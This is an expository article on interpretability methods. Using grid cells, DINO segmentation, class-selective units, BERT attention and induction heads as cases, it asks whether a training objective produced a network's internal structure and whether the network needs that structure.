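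Linearity isn't enough by itself either, since the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 was linear and one-dimensional. Fitting the map to a random network is a useful further check, because a map that fits a random network equally well gets its score from its own flexibility. Researchers should also test the same map on new inputs and on donors that differ only in properties it is supposed to ignore. These checks can expose a map that would have fitted anything, but they cannot prove that a map is right.

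## Did the training objective produce the structure?

Suppose a lab trains a network on objective X, finds structure S inside it, and shows that the network relies on S. The lab still doesn't know whether X produced S, because it hasn't seen how the network would have turned out under another objective.

S could have come from something other than the training objective. The input data may already contain it, as when the circle of months follows from which words occur near each other. The architecture can preserve or create it, and the random starting weights can have effects that persist through training. The settings of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may also matter. S may also appear under almost any objective, because many tasks need the same information. For example, knowing which words are nouns helps both in predicting the next word and in filling in hidden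 ones.

### Changing only the objective

To separate the effect of the training objective from other possible causes of the structure, the lab needs a second network with the same architecture, data, amount of computation and random seeds, but a different objective. (The seed determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.) An untrained network shows how much of the structure exists without training.

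Here is an invented example. A probe for some property is 90% accurate on a network trained on X, 86% on a matched network trained on Y, and 80% on an untrained one:

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| X and untrained | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | Training on X |
| Y and untrained | 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06 | Training on Y |
| X and Y | 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 | Choosing X instead of Y |

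If a network scores 0.90 when trained with objective X, 0.86 when trained with objective Y, and 0.80 when untrained, a lab that compared the X network only with the untrained one would attribute the full gain of 0.10 to X. But training with Y also gives a gain of 0.06, so only 0.04 comes from choosing X over Y. That difference depends on the alternative objective, and would be 0.08 if the alternative scored 0.82.

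A difference of 0.04 could also be luck. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. With five runs per objective, the standard error falls to about 0.013.

Changing only the training objective is harder than it sounds. A learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that suits objective X may be poor for objective Y, so identical settings can handicap one network. Tuning both with equal effort is fairer.

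The lab also has to compare reliance, since two networks can contain equally strong structure and use it differently. It should find the property's direction separately in each network and measure the excess damage from removing it. It should measure that damage on the same task, such as classification, which both networks can do, because their training losses may be in different units. Suppose the excess damage is 12 points in the X network and 11 in the Y network. Then X explains little of the reliance. If the figures are 12 and 1, the choice of objective greatly changed how much the network relies on the structure, although it changed the probe's accuracy by only 0.04.

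### Networks that track their position

The longest argument of this kind concerns grid cells, neurons in a part of the mammalian brain called the entorhinal cortex. A grid cell is active whenever the animal is at one of many points that form a hexagonal grid, a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Place cells, in the hippocampus, are active at one or a few locations. Neuroscientists think grid cells help animals keep track of their position by adding up their own movements, which is called path integration.

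In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained to path-integrate develop units resembling grid cells. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry their activations forward. The grids in these networks were mostly square. Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal grids in a more complicated network. Papers like these suggested that path integration explains why the brain has grid cells.

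Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities, and had to output its current position. They varied the architecture, optimiser, seed and output format, among other things. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above 0.8 on a measure of hexagonal symmetry.

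Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like units, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). The 10% figure depends on which settings the researchers tried. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, so a broader search would probably have found a lower percentage.

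### The shape of the target

The comparisons between output formats are better evidence than the overall percentage. A network's designers have to choose the format in which it outputs its position. The format can be coordinates, a distance and an angle, or the activity of many simulated place cells, each with its own preferred location. The target for each place cell depends on how far the animal is from that cell's preferred location. It can be a simple bump (a Gaussian) or a bump surrounded by a ring of negative values.

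Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks learned to track position with all these formats, but grids appeared only with one version of the ring, called a difference of softmaxes.

A one-dimensional example shows why the ring matters. Let d be the distance from the preferred location, measured in widths of the bump, and let the target be

e^(−d²/2) − 0.5e^(−d²/8)

The second term creates the negative ring. Any such curve is a sum of waves, and the strength of the wave with frequency k is, apart from a constant factor,

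e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.47 at k ≈ 0.96, a wave that repeats every 2π ÷ 0.96 ≈ 6.5 bump widths. Units reproduce these targets best when they vary at about that spacing. Without the ring, only e^(−k²/2) remains, which is largest at k = 0 and so favours no repeating pattern. Doubling the width of the target doubles the preferred spacing, and the researchers found that wider targets gave wider grids.

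The ring is hard to justify biologically, because real place cells don't have one. Their fields also vary in size, and many of the cells are active at several locations. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells several fields of different sizes, the networks tracked position just as accurately but had no grids.

Even a suitable ring did not always produce good grids. In a dense search of targets that should work in theory, one of 1,086 runs gave better grids than the standard target. Two other runs with the same settings as that one, but different seeds, gave poor grids.

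All the networks had the same task, path integration, but their training objectives differed, because the format of the target is part of the objective. In this sense the objective did help to produce the grids, through the target format, which the headline claim left out.

### The defence

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, explain the grids with a theory. They write g for a unit's activity at every position in the arena and P for the targets at every position. The best g is the one that minimises

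‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), subject to gᵀg = 1

The first term measures how badly g reconstructs the targets, and σ(g) penalises negative activity. If the targets have a ring, waves of the right spacing reconstruct them about equally well whatever their direction. The penalty then favours three waves at 120 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal grid.

They tested this on three architectures. With broad targets and no ring, all three networks developed square grids. With a ring, the patterns were irregular, but when activations also couldn't be negative, all three developed hexagonal grids. The theory predicted these results well, but one of the three networks did not path-integrate and only learned to encode place-cell activity. The formula doesn't include path integration either.

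Sorscher and colleagues also replied directly to the 2022 critique, arguing that their theory already covered its results, that grids survive changes in the width of the target, and that even Gaussian targets produce grids under the right settings. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that Sorscher and colleagues had varied the width only between 11 and 13 cm. Grids were highly sensitive to the width when it was varied between 8 and 20 cm in networks of the same size. The new code for Gaussian targets used a different architecture with 50% dropout, and it produced square grids. With little or no dropout, the grids disappeared but the networks still path-integrated.

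Both groups think the shape of the target decides whether grids appear, though their exchange suggests less agreement. Sorscher and colleagues treat that shape as a condition under which path integration leads to grids, while their critics think it builds the grids in. The critics also complain, correctly, that the 2023 paper's highlights and summary don't mention the target, although a short notice on the same page calls it essential.

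### Grids without path integration

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, had already removed path integration in a different way. They trained an image-processing network to work out its position in a simulated room from a single 64-by-64-pixel picture. The network had no memory and received no velocities, so it could not add up movements, but its units still developed grid-like maps.

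They also varied the optimiser in a network that did path-integrate. Hexagonal grids appeared only with a low learning rate and strict gradient clipping, which limits the size of the updates. With a higher learning rate, square grids began to appear. So the optimiser could determine the type of grid, even though it isn't part of the task.

These maps may be weaker evidence of grid cells than they look. Sorscher and colleagues re-examined the similar network that Banino and colleagues built and found that its units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Li and colleagues' maps need the same comparison with noise before anyone counts the units as grid cells.

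### Whether the networks rely on their grids

Even when a network path-integrates and has grid-like units, it may not use those units to path-integrate. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained Sorscher and colleagues' model in three environments and then removed units. Removing the most grid-like units increased the position error about as much as removing random ones. Removing units whose activity formed parallel bands increased the error far more, and after 200 of them were removed the network could barely path-integrate.

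The band-like and grid-like units were largely separate. The researchers identified 604 band-like units among 4,096, and only 56 of them were also among the 604 most grid-like. The overlap expected by chance was about 89 (604 × 604 ÷ 4,096).

Schøyen and colleagues nevertheless write that the appearance of grids during training suggests grids are necessary for solving path integration optimally. Their own removal experiment is evidence against this, but it measured only the error in decoded position. The grid-like units may therefore still help the network match the exact shape of its targets, which is their role according to the theory.

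Results from other models suggest that path integration does not require grid cells. For example, the network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* path-integrates but has none.

### What path integration adds

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the dispute and favour a link with path integration, but for a different reason. In the brain, grid cells form groups called modules, and the cells in a module have grids with the same spacing and orientation, shifted relative to one another. Models that only encode position can produce hexagonal grids, but these fall into two sets, rotated by 30 degrees from each other. When the same kind of model also has to path-integrate, the grids share one orientation.

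| Path integration | Target with a ring, no negative activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hexagonal grids with one orientation |
| Yes | No (coordinates or Gaussian targets) | Accurate tracking, almost no grids |
| No | Yes | Hexagonal grids with two orientations |

In these models, path integration seems to explain why the grids are aligned, and the target why there are grids at all. Dorrell and Whittington explain the alignment by noting that if all the grids in a module are shifted copies, a step north always moves activity from one cell to the same neighbour, wherever the animal is. This arrangement is inefficient for encoding position alone, because places where one cell's grid repeats produce the same activity across the whole module.

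They are less worried than Schaeffer and colleagues about fine-tuning, since the brain could simply use the settings that work. They see the ring as a greater threat to the theory because nobody has observed it in real place cells. But there are other routes to grids that don't need it. The review's most useful experiment here comes close to a matched comparison. It optimises a set of non-negative activations directly, with few neurons, and changes only the loss and whether the code must support path integration:

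| Loss | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells active at several scattered places | Several modules of grid cells |

The linear loss keeps rewarding the code for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. The nonlinear loss stops once their representations are far enough apart, which leaves more capacity for positions that are easy to confuse. The loss, path integration and the number of neurons all affect the result. With more neurons than positions, all four versions produce place cells.

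Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an accurate code for position that supports path integration under biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. They concede that it is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary. They add that standard recurrent networks seem to path-integrate differently from the brain, with the band-like units that Schøyen and colleagues found. The current position is therefore more favourable to path integration than the 2022 critique, but much narrower than the claim that grids simply emerge from it.

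The 2022 critique also explains that a network's resemblance to the brain can't show what the brain is optimising, because several objectives may have the same best solution and an objective may have more than one best solution. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, who was not involved in the work, told the McGovern Institute that reproducing a known result is less impressive than predicting a new one, because networks have so many parameters.

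### Object outlines in vision transformers

A similar claim about image networks began with *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, a way of training on images without labels. Two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher, receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. After training, the attention from the CLS token, which collects information about the whole image, traced the outlines of objects, although the network had not been taught where objects begin and end.

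Caron and colleagues wrote that information about segmentation "does not emerge as clearly" in vision transformers trained on labels. Later accounts made the contrast sharper. According to the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), segmentation emerges in self-supervised transformers but does not appear explicitly in supervised ones.

By then, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, had found similar outlines in a network trained only to classify labelled images. They changed the architecture instead of the objective. Their network, CRATE, is a "white-box" transformer, meaning that its designers derived each layer from an explicit mathematical goal. Each layer first compresses the activations for the image patches towards a few simple subspaces, then makes them sparse. An ordinary attention head uses two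 matrices to match patches with each other and a third to compute the information passed between them, while a CRATE head uses the same matrix for all three roles.

They scored the outlines by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover. If a predicted region has 60 pixels, the object has 80 and they share 40, the score is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%.

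| Architecture | Training | mIoU, small model (%) | mIoU, base model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Vision transformer | DINO | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| CRATE | Labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |

For the small model, switching a vision transformer from labels to DINO added 12.9 points, and keeping the labels but switching to CRATE added 9.8. For the larger base model, the gains were 8.1 and 4.4. Fairly good outlines therefore don't require self-supervision, but the original observation still holds for ordinary vision transformers, where DINO training goes with much better outlines. The effect of each change depends on the rest of the system, so it makes little sense to ask whether the objective or the architecture is the single source.

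The comparison between architectures is better controlled than the one between training objectives. Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and the vision transformer with the same amount of data, number of steps and optimisers. DINO has a different objective from ordinary classification, but it also uses a teacher and averaged weights. The table doesn't include a CRATE model trained with DINO, which would show whether the two gains add up. The scores describe only attention maps, so they don't show whether any of these networks relies on the outlines to recognise objects.

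### Comparisons at fixed compute

Researchers can't fill these gaps just by downloading more models. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) lists a supervised transformer trained on the image collection ImageNet-21K, and OpenCLIP, trained on the much larger LAION-2B. DINO and the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, are more closely matched because both were trained on ImageNet-1K, but they encode the positions of image patches differently.

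*Two Global Crops Suffice* (Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski, 2026) comes closer to a matched test by separating the parts of DINO-family training. DINO's standard recipe uses two large crops of each image and several small ones. The student learns to match the teacher's output for one large crop when given either the other large crop or a small one. At fixed compute, most of the semantic quality of the activations came from matching the two large crops, and the small crops did not substantially improve it.

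The fixed budget matters because each extra crop adds computation, so a recipe with more crops can look better just because it trains for longer. Caron and colleagues had stressed the importance of many crops. The new result makes the cause more specific than "self-supervision", but it compares only versions of DINO, so it doesn't measure how DINO differs from training on labels.

Ravichander and colleagues' tense experiment has a similar design, but they changed the training sentences instead of the objective. Without their second set of networks, the probe's high score would have seemed to result from the task.

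### When a second training run is too expensive

A lab that has trained one large network can still say that the network contains a structure and relies on it, if probes and controlled ablations support that. Comparing the network with a randomly initialized one may also justify saying that training strengthened the structure, but not that a particular objective did.

Refuting the claim that a training objective is necessary or sufficient for a structure doesn't require a matched pair of networks. If one network has the structure without having trained on the objective, the objective isn't necessary, whatever else differs between the networks. CRATE showed this for self-supervision. If a network learned the objective but lacks the structure, the objective isn't sufficient, as the path-integrating networks without grids showed. A lab can often find such counterexamples among models that other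 people have already trained. It needs matched networks only to measure how much of the structure comes from the objective.

To test whether the training objective produced structure S, a lab can train small networks on objectives X and Y, with several seeds each, and report the difference at that scale. It could also continue training one checkpoint of the large network briefly on each objective, using the same data. This measures what further training on X adds compared with further training on Y, but not how the structure first arose. If the lab can do neither, it can still write "a network trained on X contains S and relies on it", and list the data, architecture and optimiser settings that might equally explain why.

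## Does the network need to learn the structure?

Comparing training objectives can show why a structure appeared, but not whether the network would have done worse if it had never learned that structure. Ablating the finished network doesn't show this either. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that ablation removes a part from a network that learned to work with it. A network that never had the part might have learned another way to do the task.

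In network A from the earlier example, setting unit 1 to zero raises the average squared error from 0 to 1. But if unit 1 had been stuck at zero from the start of training, the network could have learned to output unit 2, which has the same value, and its error would still be 0. The two questions therefore need separate measurements:

cost of ablation = loss with the structure ablated − loss of the intact network

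cost of training without it = loss after training without the structure − loss after normal training

For unit 1 in network A, the first cost is 1 and the second is 0.

Researchers can't simply delete a structure before training, because it doesn't exist yet and could form in many places. They can add a penalty to the loss instead:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × amount of structure

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The researchers train new networks from scratch with different values of λ, then compare them on the original task, leaving the penalty out of the score. The measure of structure has to change smoothly with the weights, because training adjusts them in small steps.

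### Training against class-selective units

Leavitt and Morcos used this method on class-selective units, which respond mainly to one class of image. Their loss was

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity with the index that Morcos and colleagues had used. They averaged it within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units didn't dominate the average. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative α suppresses selectivity.

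For example, if α is −1, a network with a cross-entropy of 1.00 and a mean selectivity of 0.35 has a loss of 1.35. A network with a cross-entropy of 1.05 and a mean selectivity of 0.22 has a loss of 1.27, so training favours the second network even though it is slightly worse at classifying.

They trained three kinds of image classifier, one on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and two on CIFAR-10. They used 20 random seeds for each setting.

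| Network and images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About −2 |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 |

Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose at every tested value of α from −0.1 to −2.5, so the gain from 51.57% to 53.60% did not depend on one lucky setting. Promoting selectivity instead lowered ResNet18's accuracy, even at the smallest increase tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

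In ResNet20, promoting selectivity also left many units "dead", meaning that they output zero for every image. The dead units alone could have explained the damage. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a kind of unit that can't die in this way. No dead units remained, but accuracy still collapsed.

These results are good evidence that the networks normally learn more single-unit selectivity than they need, but weaker evidence that the normal amount does harm. Only one of the three networks improved, and reducing selectivity may not explain all of its gain, because many penalties improve accuracy on new images by discouraging a network from memorising its training images. A penalty on some unrelated property, tuned just as carefully, would have shown how much of the gain came from reducing selectivity.

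The results don't conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing a bed detector makes a network much worse at recognising bedrooms. A network can depend on its bed detector even if another network could learn to recognise bedrooms without one.

### Checking that the selectivity had not moved

A network could reduce this penalty without losing any information about classes. Suppose two units have activations of (10, 9) for every cat and (9, 10) for every dog. Each unit has a selectivity of only 1/19, or about 0.05, but a direction in activation space still separates the classes, because unit 1 minus unit 2 is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs.

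Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares the activations of two networks while ignoring rotations and similar linear changes. If suppression had only rearranged the same information in this way, the suppressed networks should have been about as similar to normal networks as to one another. At nearly every setting, they were less similar to normal networks than to one another. This shows that the activations had changed in more than these linear ways, but not that they had lost selectivity.

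For a second, more direct check, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity, first shifting the activations along each direction so that the lowest was zero. This search would find the direction in the cat and dog example. The highest selectivity it found also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had not just moved selectivity from units to directions.

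In the last two convolutional layers, however, this maximum hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the next step has to separate the classes. Penalising only the last three layers also lowered ResNet20's accuracy, while penalising only the first three had little or no effect. The experiment shows that networks can manage with *units* that are much less selective, but not that they can do without class-selective directions near the output. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, by the same two researchers, proposes a related test on trained networks, which compares the damage from removing selective directions with the damage from removing selective units.

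### Units that may matter only early in training

If networks need so little class selectivity, it is odd that they learn so much. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an explanation by tracking selectivity in the four groups of layers in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the first three but stayed high in the last.

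They ablated units at different epochs, starting with the most selective, and measured accuracy relative to the intact network at the same epoch. In the first and third groups, removing the selective units did more damage early in training than later, while the damage from removing random units stayed about the same. The pattern was less clear in the second group. But in all three groups, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch.

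The researchers then penalised selectivity in the first three groups with α = −20. Networks penalised from the start did much worse than normal ones, but those penalised from epoch 5 did almost as well as normal. Delaying the penalty until epoch 1 avoided most of the harm. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is critical in the first epoch and that the selective units in a finished network are mostly "vestigial", left over from that period.

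The timing effect is striking, but "critical" is probably too strong a word for it. When the researchers switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20. It may have gone through its selective phase late, but missing that phase at the usual time did no lasting harm. The penalty was also very strong. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the cross-entropy from guessing among 1,000 classes (ln 1000, or 6.9). Any penalty of that size could disrupt a network that has barely begun to learn, regardless of what the penalty targets. At α = −1, applying the penalty from the start made little difference.

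### Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT

In BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found that this structure forms abruptly about 20,000 steps into training. Soon afterwards, BERT gets much better at BLiMP, the benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. To find out whether the grammatical ability depends on the structure, they trained BERT with the loss

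word-prediction loss + λ × sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs of words

where γ is the highest attention that any head gives to the link between the two words. They trained three seeds for each version:

| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
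| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made BERT worse at both predicting words and judging grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but the table supports a weaker claim. The suppressed model still beat guessing, which would score 50% on BLiMP, by about half as much as the normal model did. The 13-point difference at 300,000 steps is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 7 points from three seeds.

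Promoting the structure raised the loss by about 0.6 without clearly improving grammar. Suppressing it briefly gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but that advantage had disappeared by 300,000. After longer suppression, the sharp rise in grammatical attention never occurred, even with the penalty switched off.

Comparing only finished networks would not have revealed any of this. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, the strength of the structure was unrelated to loss or BLiMP accuracy, perhaps because all 25 had enough of it that the remaining differences didn't matter.

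The penalty may also have made BERT worse at grammar by reducing its use of nearby words. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed BERT paid less attention to nearby words in general, apparently relying more on distant context. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but have no grammatical link.

Chen and colleagues accept that something closely associated with the structure could have caused the improvement in grammar. But they note that each time they changed when the structure formed, the improvement still came after it.

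### Taking away the reason to copy

Many researchers thought that language models begin to learn tasks from examples in the prompt when induction heads, which copy from earlier text, suddenly appear. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the training signal for copying, which suppressed induction heads without penalising them. If "Harry Potter" appeared twice in a passage, for instance, predicting the second "Potter" did not count towards the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

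They trained billion-parameter language models with and without this change. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the altered model's accuracy at the end of training was 66% lower than the normal model's. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads strongly matched earlier occurrences of the current token, while the altered model had one such head.

This study has the kind of control that the others lack, a third model that ignored as many tokens as the altered model, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the altered one. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens the researchers excluded, not from having fewer tokens to learn from.

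The altered model could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries with theirs, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When prompts that contained the right answer in one of their examples were excluded, the altered model did better than the normal one, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

So this ability doesn't need the usual burst of induction heads. It may still need some copying, because about a third of the normal copying ability remained. A stricter version cut copying by 89%. When the examples excluded the answers, that model still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. The main comparison used one seed per model, though two further seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

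### Reaching the same result by another route

A network that does equally well without a structure may do the same job in another way. For example, Sun and colleagues concluded from ablations that LLaMA2-7B depends on massive activations as constants. They then trained GPT-2 with extra vectors in its attention layers that could supply such constants directly. The model never formed massive activations and performed just as well.

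This experiment is more informative than a penalty would be because it also tests an explanation of what the structure is for. If massive activations had formed anyway, the idea that they serve as constants would have looked doubtful. Other changes to the architecture affect them too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that they grew steadily as the size of each attention head increased from 8 to 128 dimensions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a modification that suppresses massive activations but leaves attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much attention while carrying little information. Since the two usually occur together, a researcher who suppressed both might credit one with the effects of the other.

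### Four combinations

A finished network may or may not rely on a structure, and training may or may not need it. Each combination has at least a candidate:

| | Training needs it | Training does as well without it |
|---|---|---|
| The finished network relies on it | Grammatical attention in BERT | Massive activations |
| The finished network does not rely on it | Class-selective units in the earlier layers of ResNet-50 | Induction heads, for learning tasks that require more than copying |

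The evidence is clearest for massive activations, although the ablation and the retraining used different models. For grammatical attention, the retraining experiment suggests that it is necessary during training. The evidence that trained networks rely on it comes from earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues, which found that pruning specialised heads did more damage than pruning other heads.

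The entry for induction heads combines the retraining result with Yin and Steinhardt's ablations in larger models, where removing induction heads but keeping the function-vector heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. The entry holds only for these tasks, because induction heads matter a great deal for repeating earlier text.

The class-selective units are the least certain case. Removing them from the fully trained ResNet-50 did less damage than removing random units, but it may still have done some. It is also unclear whether the early penalty did harm by suppressing selectivity or just by being so strong. Repeating the experiment with an equally strong early penalty on a different property would help settle this.
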